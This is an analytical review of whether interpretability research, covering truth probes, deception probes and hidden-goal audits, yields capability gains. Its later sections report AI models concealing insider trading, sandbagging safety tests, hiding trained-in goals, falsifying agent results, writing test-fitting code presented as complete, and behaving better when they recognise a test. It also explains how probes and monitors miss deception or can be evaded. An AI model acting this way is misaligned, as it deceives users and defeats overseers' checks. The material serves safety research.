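A truth probe can also make a model cheaper to run without changing it. Models that reason in writing often reach the correct answer and then keep checking it. Zhang and colleagues built a probe to cut this waste, extending earlier studies, such as *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, that used a model's internals to tell true statements from false ones.

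They split each reasoning text wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signaled a change of course. Another model extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and labeled it right or wrong by comparing it with the known solution. They then trained the probe to predict these labels from the reasoning model's activations at the end of each piece. Many of the best probes were simple weighted sums of the activations.

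Suppose the confidence threshold for stopping is 0.9 and three successive answers score 0.35, 0.72 and 0.94. The model stops after the third.

The 24% saving mentioned earlier slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.6% to 88.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. A stricter threshold kept accuracy at 88.6% and still saved 19%. The probe also did up to 5 points better than a rule that used about as many tokens but always stopped after a fixed number of answers, so the gain came from the timing of the stops.

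It is unclear how well a single probe works across different tasks. Probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on mathematics were only slightly better than chance on logic puzzles. A year later, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reported that a single stopping probe, trained without dataset-specific supervision, did about as well as separate probes. However, the later probe has a different purpose. It predicts whether more reasoning is needed, and a model's answer may settle long before anyone could tell that it is correct.

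### Why a detector turns into a training tool

A detector assigns a number to a piece of text or to the activations behind it. If the number is high for bad outputs, a developer can use it to choose the best of several answers, throw out bad training examples, decide when to stop, or set a reward, even if the detector is sometimes wrong.

In an example with invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 draft answers are wrong, and a detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It therefore flags 120 wrong answers and 40 right ones. If a developer discards the flagged answers, 840 remain, of which 80 are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 9.5%, even though the detector missed 40% of the wrong answers.

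Two conditions determine whether this improves a product. The score has to track something that users or developers value, and it has to be better or cheaper than the other signals they could use. Truth easily meets the first. (A probe for deception also produces a score, but it is less clear what a developer would gain in performance by training on it.)

The Gemma project meets the second criterion mainly because its probes are cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that over the first 300 training steps, rewards from Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, and the probes about $3,800. These estimates exclude the initial labelling of 5 million claims, so the advantage is largest for someone who trains for a long time or reuses the probes.

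Researchers can quickly turn a detector into a training reward. Three months after the Gemma project, Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, reused that project's probe design to discourage padding in written reasoning. They forced models to answer after each step, found the first step at which the answer was correct, and labelled everything after it as padding. During training, any attempt with a high average padding score received no reward.

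On grade-school mathematics, the reasoning became 19% shorter and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0%, although the margins of error overlap. On programming problems, the share of answers the probe flagged as padded fell from 27% to 8%, but final accuracy also fell, from 21.4% to 18.3%. This is another successful test, but the method's benefit is less certain than the term "drop-in extension" to normal training might suggest.

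Rewarding a model with a number read from activations is an old practice that did not depend on interpretability. Developers already train separate networks, called reward models, to predict which answers people will prefer. In the comments on Neel Nanda's post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one participant points out that a common kind of reward model is basically a probe on a language model's final activations. The newer ideas are to read the model's own intermediate layers and to look there for a specific concept.

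Training for factual accuracy doesn't require probes either. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, with a language model checking answers, substantially improved models' recall of facts on new questions. That approach suits short questions with known answers, while probes make it affordable to grade long texts with dozens of claims. In the Gemma project, the probes' advantage over other graders is probably the lower cost of grading such texts, which matters less as checking becomes cheaper.

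### If accuracy is a safety goal

One could object that none of this is spillover. A model that invents a drug dose is dangerous, so a method that makes it invent less is an effective safety method. On this view, the cases show that safety and capability overlap, which was already known.

The objection is partly right. Prasad and colleagues set out to reduce hallucinations, so their result isn't spillover from their own project. Any spillover came from the earlier work on reading truth from activations, which Prasad's and Zhang's teams both built on.

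But as the sampling model illustrated, overlap is why a project's target is a poor guide to its spillover. A more accurate model benefits its developer just as much if safety researchers also wanted it. The objection is stronger under the relative standard, because here the capability gain and the safety gain arrive together.

A model is honest if its statements match what its internals represent as true, and accurate if they match the world. Retracting a claim mostly makes a model more honest, since it admits that it can't support the claim. Correcting a claim also requires it to produce the right fact. Of the hallucinations that the Gemma system caught, it corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and mishandled the rest. Most of its successes were therefore retractions, and its lower MMLU score doesn't suggest that it knew more about the world. Users may still prefer such a model, but there is little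 evidence of a gain in general ability. The best evidence for one is the MMLU improvement from *Inference-Time Intervention*, which comes from a 2023 model that was weak by later standards.

This distinction doesn't help with early stopping. Saving 19% of tokens at the same accuracy makes a model cheaper to run but no more honest, and the method came partly from research on detecting falsehood. Early stopping is therefore a clearer case of spillover than the more elaborate Gemma project, but the spillover is modest because developers have many other ways to shorten reasoning.

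In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda similarly counts preventing reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, as both safety and capabilities. If a count assigns each result to only one category, the answer will depend on who sorts them.

### Does the detector still work after training?

Safety researchers also worry that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade the detector instead of giving up the behaviour. The developer would then see good scores from a model that hadn't improved, and would have lost a tool for checking it. Nanda describes the hope of keeping interpretability as a "test set", a check not used in training.

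The Gemma project reduced the risk by running its probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the trained model writes, and the probes read the copy's activations. The trained model can therefore increase its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that produces misleading activations in the copy, but Gemini's grades, which don't depend on the probes, also improved during training, so this was not the main effect.

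Afterwards, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes directly on the trained model. The localization and classification probes caught 61% of its hallucinations, compared with 62% of the original model's, with nearly the same number of false alarms. Training had not rewarded the model for evading these two probes, so the other two probes are a harder test. They still chose good corrections, with a success rate of about 55% whether they read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. Goodfire concludes that the model could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations.

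Parekh and Goyal also used a frozen copy, and their probe kept working too. With fresh labels, it separated padded from unpadded reasoning perfectly before, during and after training. The probe had done worse on held-out examples when they first built it, so the audit may have used easier cases.

Nanda expects the risk to depend on how developers use the probe in training. He thinks that using the probe's score only as a reward gives the model less information about how to defeat the probe than adjusting the weights directly to lower the score. He is more worried about developers who keep retraining the probe, because each new version pushes the model further towards internals that no probe can read. A commenter on his post fears that rewards are the riskier method, because they might teach the model to evade many probes at once, while direct adjustment would probably defeat only one. Nanda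 replied that he would prefer to see experiments on the question rather than guess.

The Gemma experiment is one such test, but it covered one behaviour over 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training could change the outcome. It was also an easy case in one respect, because a false date brought no benefit, so giving the correct date or expressing uncertainty was a simple way for Gemma to earn the reward.

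## Attempts to measure spillover across many studies, from 2024

People noticed induction heads, attention sinks and truth probes because they led to further results, so these cases can't show how often interpretability research leads to better models. That requires counting across many studies. The most thorough attempt is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), which measured how much interpretability and analysis research has influenced the rest of natural language processing.

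### A citation graph and a survey

The study's citation graph starts with 9,248 papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, NLP's two leading conferences. Of these, 477 belonged to the interpretability and analysis track. The graph also includes the papers that the 9,248 cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384.

Within the two conferences, 63% of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers came from papers in other tracks. For papers outside the conferences, a classifier predicted the track, and in one check it recognised only 42% of the interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues consider this error conservative. But when the classifier misses an interpretability paper that cites another one, the citation is counted as coming from outside the field, so the full citation graph may overstate how often outside researchers cite interpretability work.

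Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers outside the interpretability track to see what those papers do. The search engine Semantic Scholar had labelled each one as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Just over a third, or roughly 150, propose new methods. But of the 50 most-cited papers from other tracks, 28 don't have this label for any interpretability paper, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability probably didn't drive the most influential work. The other 22 do have the label, so a reader who trusts it could conclude from the same data that interpretability had more influence.

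"From Insights to Actions" (2024) includes a survey of 138 people, 61% of whom don't work on interpretability. Most agreed that the previous five years' progress would have been slower but still possible without interpretability findings. People who work on interpretability gave it less credit than people who don't. They may know the field better, or they may be judging the average paper while outsiders read only the famous ones.

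Opinions also varied by subfield. Interpretability was rated very important for work on bias by 72% of respondents and for work on reasoning by 63%. Engineering for large language models, where one would most expect capability spillover, came last, and 31% thought interpretability was not important for it. But 41% of respondents were PhD students and only one was a practitioner outside research, so they probably know more about research papers than about products.

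These figures don't test the claim about targets, because Mosbach and colleagues didn't sort papers by target. Their definition of the field is also broader than the one used here, since it covers studies of behaviour. One of their examples of influence is that new methods for reducing bias cite datasets that measure stereotypes, which can be built without looking inside a network. Their sample of two conferences also leaves out the machine learning conferences, forums and company blogs where much of the research on circuits appeared.

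### Why citations are weak evidence

A citation, like the acknowledgments in the H3 and Hyena papers, doesn't show what a team would have done without the finding. A researcher who got an idea from an interpretability paper and one who already had the idea and found the paper while writing up both add the same link to the citation graph. Mosbach and colleagues found that other papers cite influential interpretability work most often as background.

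Citations also miss any use that companies keep secret. A citation count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on spillover.

The survey has the advantage of asking about the counterfactual directly. But "slower" could mean a delay of a week or three years, and respondents had to judge a whole field at once.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Mosbach co-wrote, proposes a stricter standard. An action counts only if somebody made a decision that they would not have made without an interpretability finding. The paper rates work by how concretely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. The indirect-object circuit rates low on both scales. ROME, the method for editing facts, rates high on both, although editing never became a standard way to improve models. A high rating therefore corresponds to the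 second level of evidence, a successful test, and doesn't imply adoption.

Orgad and colleagues don't rate the whole field. Their closest figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. The share would probably be higher among papers not submitted to a workshop on that theme. Orgad and colleagues also count improvements in safety and in performance as the same kind of success, so anyone using their scales to study spillover would have to separate the two.

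### How closely safety scores follow capability

Citations trace influence between papers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked at the models instead, and asked whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety mostly measure general capability. For chat models, their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and grade-school mathematics, and rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
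2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to one. This sum is the capability score, and it captures 70.8% of the variation in the table.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The capability score is 4.58 for Llama-3 70B, 1.10 for Llama-3 8B, and −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

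The correlation between rankings, known as Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6·(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and each *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. (The formula assumes no ties.) For example, five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability might rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on truthfulness. Four of them are off by one place, so the squares add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

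Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.812 between the capability score and TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions that *Inference-Time Intervention* used to find its truthful directions. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, but a combined score usually correlates more strongly with each benchmark than the benchmarks do with one another. If the capability score captures 70.8% of the variation in those benchmarks, its correlation with a typical one is about √0.708, or 0.84. TruthfulQA is therefore tied to general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test.

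Other safety benchmarks gave very different results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.332 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventures | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
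| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, and MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. This contrast fits the earlier distinction between abilities and tendencies, and suggests safety properties are too varied to have a single rate of spillover. Ren and colleagues draw a similar distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark, because they found intuitive arguments predicted the correlations poorly.

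The study excludes interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. Its correlations also don't test for spillover, because they show that more capable models tend to be more truthful, not that research on truthfulness makes models more capable.

It would be more useful to calculate one model's capability score before and after an interpretability method changes the model. For instance, the truthful shift in *Inference-Time Intervention* raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score by 4.5 points. If MMLU had a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 15 points across models (both figures are invented), and the other benchmark scores didn't change, the capability score would rise by 0.3 × 4.5/15 = 0.09. The two Llama-3 models' capability scores differ by 3.48, about 39 times as much.

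This would put methods with different targets on one scale, but the scale doesn't measure efficiency. A probe that stops a model's reasoning early, keeping the same accuracy with fewer tokens, would score zero, and so would StreamingLLM's speed-up. Some of the best-documented gains are in efficiency, so the comparison would need a second measure, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The comparison would also miss whatever other people later build on a finding.

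### Improvements without a matching safety success

In August 2025, Potts argued that critics underrate how much interpretability has already improved models. He cites induction heads, attention sinks, a 2013 method by Zeiler and Fergus that helped them find a leading image classifier, and the discovery of register tokens, which improved transformers for images. He thinks the list could be very long.

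Potts makes no such claim for safety, where he writes that he has no success story to point to. His example is when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing later training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an analysis of activations to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

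Barez and colleagues share some of this doubt. They write that many interpretability researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, but that this is largely untested. Orgad and colleagues are a little more positive. They cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of its model Claude as an example of a concrete, tested action.

According to Potts, interpretability as a whole has a poor ratio of safety benefit to capability gain. However, he groups results by what they achieved rather than grouping projects by what they set out to learn. He also leaves out projects that improved nothing. Some of the difference between his two lists may exist because capability gains are easier to demonstrate than safety benefits, since a better model scores higher on benchmarks while an accident that never happened leaves no record.

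### Predictors that compete with the target

Four other characteristics of a project might predict spillover better than its target. To compare them fairly, a coder needs rules for scoring a paper without knowing what became of it. These would do:

- Training signal: score 1 if the method assigns a number to each new output without human help, because developers can turn such a number into a reward. Otherwise score 0.
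- Current component: score 1 if the researchers demonstrate the finding in one of that year's five most capable families of open-weight models, judged by a fixed set of benchmarks. Otherwise score 0. (A looser rule, such as whether leading models contain attention heads, would give almost every paper a 1 and predict nothing.)
- Completeness: score 0 for a correlation, 1 if changing a component changes the behaviour as predicted, and 2 if the explained part reproduces most of the behaviour after the researchers disable the rest.
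- Demand from engineers: count the papers outside interpretability that addressed the same cost or fault in the previous 12 months. Later papers don't count, because a famous finding attracts engineers.

Retrieval heads and the indirect-object circuit show how the scoring works. The entries for demand are rough judgements, not counts. The circuit gets a 0 for the current component because it comes from GPT-2 small, and much stronger open models existed by 2022.

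| | Retrieval heads | Indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | General mechanism | General mechanism |
| Training signal | 0 | 0 |
| Current component | 1 | 0 |
| Completeness | 1 | 2 |
| Demand from engineers | High | Low |
| Best-known later use | Saving memory on long texts | Other interpretability research |

Target and training signal can't explain why only retrieval heads led to a more efficient method, since the two findings don't differ on either. Completeness would predict the opposite result, because researchers understood the less useful finding more fully. This is only weak evidence against the view that spillover grows with understanding, since people who hold that view have in mind far more complete knowledge than either study provides. Demand for the finding and its focus on a component of current models both fit the result, but this pair can't separate them. Separating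 them would require findings about current models that no engineer was looking for, and findings about outdated models that address a pressing efficiency problem.

### A study that could separate them

Such a study would have to begin with a sample of papers rather than known successes. If the papers dated from 2022 to 2024, people would have had at least two years to use them. A keyword search wouldn't be enough to find them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that "mechanistic interpretability" returned only 24 papers in the Web of Science database, while the same phrase elsewhere returned work unrelated to neural networks. People would have to screen conference programmes, company publications and forum posts by hand.

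Spillover is hard to measure mainly because it is rare. In the invented count near the beginning, 5% of general-mechanism papers and 4% of safety-property papers had spillover. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 6,700 papers of each kind. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), mechanistic interpretability reached 100 papers in 2025 across three venues. Detecting a difference between 10% and 3% would take only about 190 papers of each kind. A random sample of realistic size could therefore confirm the claim if the difference is large, but not if it is small.

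Medical researchers who study rare diseases face the same problem, so they often start with patients and compare them with similar healthy people. Researchers studying spillover would start with technical reports on released models and papers on new methods, and trace each gain back to any interpretability finding behind it. For each finding that was used, they would draw three unused findings from the same year. In the invented count, papers with spillover include 3.75 general-mechanism papers for each safety-property paper, while those without include 2.97. The ratio of these figures is 1.26, close to the true ratio of 1.25.

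The coders would record the target, the four rival predictors, the method, and whether the researchers were trying to improve models. By a common rule of thumb, the study would need at least ten cases of spillover per predictor, or 70 cases for seven predictors. With three comparison papers for each case, the total would be 280 papers. At a spillover rate of 5%, a random sample would have to include 1,400 papers to yield 70 cases. There may not be 70 cases of adoption, in which case the study would have to settle for findings that led to a successful test.

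Existing reviews sort papers in other ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) selects them by type of model, method, date and kind of evidence. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in the field, grades ten papers on four dimensions. It also publishes a justification for each grade, a practice worth copying. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, including pragmatic work on immediate safety problems and ambitious work towards complete understanding.

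Two people would code each project's target by reading only the paper's title, abstract and introduction and recording what the researchers wanted to learn. Different people would code the later uses, so that knowing about a use couldn't influence the choice of target. Truthfulness and situational awareness would go into a third category, and the analysis would be run twice, counting them once as safety properties and once as general mechanisms. If the result changed, the claim would depend on how these two topics were classified.

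Coders would also need a better check than the share of papers on which they agree. If two coders each labelled a random 5% of papers as having spillover, they would still agree on 90.5% of them, because both would usually answer no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random coders would score about 0, and perfect coders would score 1.

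The counterfactual gain is the hardest outcome to code, but two kinds of evidence would help. One is a comparison that removes the interpretability finding and keeps everything else. Ma and Okazaki did this by replacing retrieval heads with random ones. The other is the time until somebody independently published the same idea. StreamingLLM and LM-Infinite appeared in the same year, which suggests that the delay would have been short if either had not been published. A long wait is harder to interpret, because few people reinvent a method they can already download.

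The analysis would first compare spillover between the two targets, then check whether the difference remained among papers with similar scores on the other predictors. If the difference disappeared after accounting for demand from engineers, that could mean general-mechanism research spills over more because it more often deals with problems engineers already have. The target would then still help someone who knew nothing else about a project predict its spillover, but it would add little for a funder who could check demand directly.

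## Detecting deception and hidden goals, from 2025

Truth probes have an obvious commercial use, but it is harder to see how learning that a model has a secret political loyalty would help a developer build a better product. If a project's target predicts its capability spillover, research on deception and hidden goals should have the least.

### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads somebody on purpose. Earlier probes mostly distinguished true statements from false ones, but a false statement can be an honest mistake, so Apollo wanted to detect the intention to deceive.

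Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how such a probe learns. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. In their version, it uses only activations from the part of the statement before the last five tokens, such as "The blue whale is the". Those words don't reveal whether the statement will be true, so the probe has to rely on how the prompt changed the activations.

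Apollo tested its probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings very unlike trivia. In one, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression, a standard way to fit a weighted sum, separated deceptive responses from unrelated conversations better than the other methods tested, including probes built on sparse autoencoder features.

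*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives Apollo's AUROC scores as 0.96–0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deception in practice. A company that monitors millions of ordinary conversations has to set the threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare, and the detector then catches only the deception that scores above it. *AgentDecept* (2026) measured this on transcripts of AI agents that use tools. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

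The 2% false-alarm rate applies to each turn, so if false alarms are independent, an honest run of 20 turns has a 33% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only signs of falsification present in the text, and a probe on Gemini's own activations might do better.

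### Where the probes fail

Natarajan and colleagues tried Apollo's original pair of prompts on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game that explicitly asks the model to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, it scored 0.374, so honest answers tended to score higher than lies.

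In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

They trained 2,000 probes to find out what affects performance, and the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation. They then wrote separate prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment and white lies. The best all-round probe raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each set of responses gave 0.797, but they picked it after seeing the results, so this is closer to an upper limit. On artificial tests where they knew the kind of deception in advance,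 the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases.

A probe trained directly on examples from each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain the information. It is hard to find without labelled examples of the deception one wants to catch.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that probes' performance depends on their training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on cases where the model complied scored close to zero on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely, ranking almost every pair of answers the wrong way round. Probes also trained on deceptive cases scored 1.000. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes failed on unfamiliar writing styles. Training on more varied text largely fixed this, with scores of about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data.

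Ordinary training can also break a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning left probes with an average score of 0.376 outside their original domain, even though the training did not reward the models for evading them. The Gemma probes that graded corrections held up much better, but their developers tested them on the same kind of text they were trained on.

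### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

An auditor usually has to work out what a model's problem is, whereas a probe is used to look for a problem that somebody has already named. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a goal and trained it to keep the goal secret. They then challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. Three of the four found that the model was pursuing a form of reward hacking, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One of the study's techniques was to have the model write the user's next message, in case it revealed there what it had learned to hide as an assistant.

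A human team can attempt such an audit only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated the exercise with AI agents, which can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and a tool for searching the training data were key to success. Anthropic had also used the audited model to develop the agents, so these figures may be too high.

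One model with one hidden goal is a small sample for judging tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by training each of 14 behaviours into models in four ways. The behaviours include flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

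| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods that only give the model text and read its output. A second model writes the varied prompts, and without it the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which gave the investigator false leads.

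Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help in some cases. For one model that secretly opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successful audits out of 16 from 1 to 8, although two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

The training method probably explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the earlier finding that interpretability was key. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. For these models, the five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, which also penalised confessions, audits using the same tools succeeded 3 to 4 percentage points less often than audits using chat alone. Marks and colleagues had also used descriptive documents, so their model may have been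 unusually well suited to interpretability. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a hidden goal would arise by accident.

### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests

Anthropic also used interpretability to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit unethical behavior, such as deleting evidence against the model. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, acted unethically in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 did so in none, but in more than 80% of cases its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model separately, couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained its low rates of deception.

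Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this recognition. Some were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one direction at a time while the model worked through the scenarios.

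Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also brought back misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced none. The random features served as a control, because any strong enough disturbance might have made the model behave badly.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents the case as a broken safety test that interpretability researchers fixed, revealing a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. But that was the highest rate any direction produced, and most produced 0–5%. The 8% figure shouldn't be read as the model's true rate of misbehaviour outside tests.

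The effect also varied widely between tests. In scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 never did. Suppressing recognition raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to only a few percent, so recognition seems to account for a small part of the improvement there. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero.

Google DeepMind says Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic thinks its findings can be explained without such a strategy, since recognising a test could remind the model of its principles. The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision. Unsteered models usually discuss such decisions when they misbehave.

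### How a capability gain could arise

No well-known capability gain builds on Apollo's probes, the hidden-goal audit or the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, but a systematic search that found none would be stronger evidence. The citation study by Mosbach and colleagues can't provide that evidence because it predates all three. We can still say where a gain would be likely to appear.

Agents are the most obvious place to look for spillover. An agent that invents a test result or hides a failed step wastes its user's time, so developers have a commercial reason to detect falsification. *AuditBench* includes a familiar example, in which a model given an impossible programming problem writes code that produces the expected answers for the known test cases, then presents it as a complete solution. A developer could use a falsification probe as a training reward, much as Prasad and colleagues did with their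 hallucination probes. That would be a capability gain only if the agent completed more tasks, rather than just admitting failure more often.

Suppressing test recognition could also make an agent more willing to work. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 refused to manage a mine because it suspected a test. A model that refused a customer's unusual request for the same reason would be less useful. But when Anthropic suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model kept maximising production after learning that the mine was poisoning people downstream. A developer who used this method would risk making the model less cautious as well as more compliant.

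Detectors could also clean training data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded agent runs of 20 turns each, and 100 of them contain falsified results. A filter with *AgentDecept*'s detection rate of 57% and a 2% chance of a false alarm per turn would remove 57 of the falsified runs, along with about 300 of the 900 honest ones. The falsified share would fall from 10% to 6.7%. If the chance of a false alarm were 2% per run instead of per turn, the filter would remove only about 18 honest runs, and the falsified share would fall to 4.6%.

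Audits might help with data in a different way. If an auditor traces a strange behaviour to particular training documents, the developer can remove them. The behaviour may be one that annoys customers, such as constant flattery.

Finally, faster audits could lead to earlier releases. Anthropic writes that audits take a lot of researchers' time and that people working without assistance may not keep up as the number of models grows. It has used its auditing agents on Claude 4 models. If automation cut an audit from four weeks to one, customers could get the model three weeks sooner. The model would be no more capable and no cheaper to run, so this is faster deployment rather than capability spillover, although it might put the same pressure on competitors.

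Monitoring after release could become cheaper too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes a probe by McKenzie and colleagues (2025) that recognises high-stakes conversations. The probe performed about as well as monitors based on language models while using up to a million times less computation. This saves money only if the developer would otherwise have paid for one of those monitors.

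Interpretability can also slow a release. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gave Anthropic a reason to trust a perfect score less, and Anthropic recommends making audits of a model's internals a standard part of pre-release testing.

(Findings about safety behaviour can also help people weaken it, but that is misuse rather than spillover.)

### Why so little spillover is visible

Perhaps deception detection is a narrow target, and even an excellent detector would have few other uses. If so, companies would adopt better detectors over the next few years, while researchers building stronger models would continue to ignore them. Natarajan and colleagues' work fits this view in one respect, because they advise each organisation to build probes for the particular deception it fears, and such specialised probes are hard to reuse.

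This explanation is much more convincing for some safety properties than for others. A detector for falsified test results has an obvious use in making a model better at programming, but a detector for secret loyalty to a foreign government does not.

Another possibility is that the methods are still too weak to be useful for anything. In that case, safety benefits and capability spillover would both stay low until the methods improve, then rise together. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is disappointed with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, and finds that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long written reasoning. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the most important safety failures.

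But weakness can't be the whole explanation, because truth probes are just as simple and have already reduced the compute needed to run models. An important difference is that Zhang and colleagues could label their examples using known solutions, whereas reliable examples of a model deceiving on purpose are much harder to collect. Natarajan and colleagues got scores above 0.99 with matching examples, which suggests that labels may be the main obstacle. Developers can obtain labels for falsified agent work, for instance by rerunning the agent's code. If those labels are enough, spillover from this kind of detector could come soon, without any breakthrough in interpretability.

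The work may also be too recent to have led to capability gains. Researchers found a use for retrieval heads within six months, but truth probes took longer. *Inference-Time Intervention* appeared in 2023, the early-stopping probe in 2025, and the Gemma training method in 2026. On that schedule, the deception probes and audits of 2025 would lead to their first capability gains in 2027 or 2028. These delays come only from findings that were eventually used, so they probably understate the delay for a typical finding. Still, if deception probes were in wide use by the end of 2028 and no gain had appeared, their recency would be a weak explanation.

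Falsified work by agents is a good test case for these explanations, because developers want to prevent it and can label it. If they start training agents against a probe that detects it and the agents complete more tasks, then the target was not narrow, at least for this property. In that case, the earlier lack of spillover was a matter of time if the probes of 2025 are good enough for this training, or the methods were too weak if developers first need much better probes.

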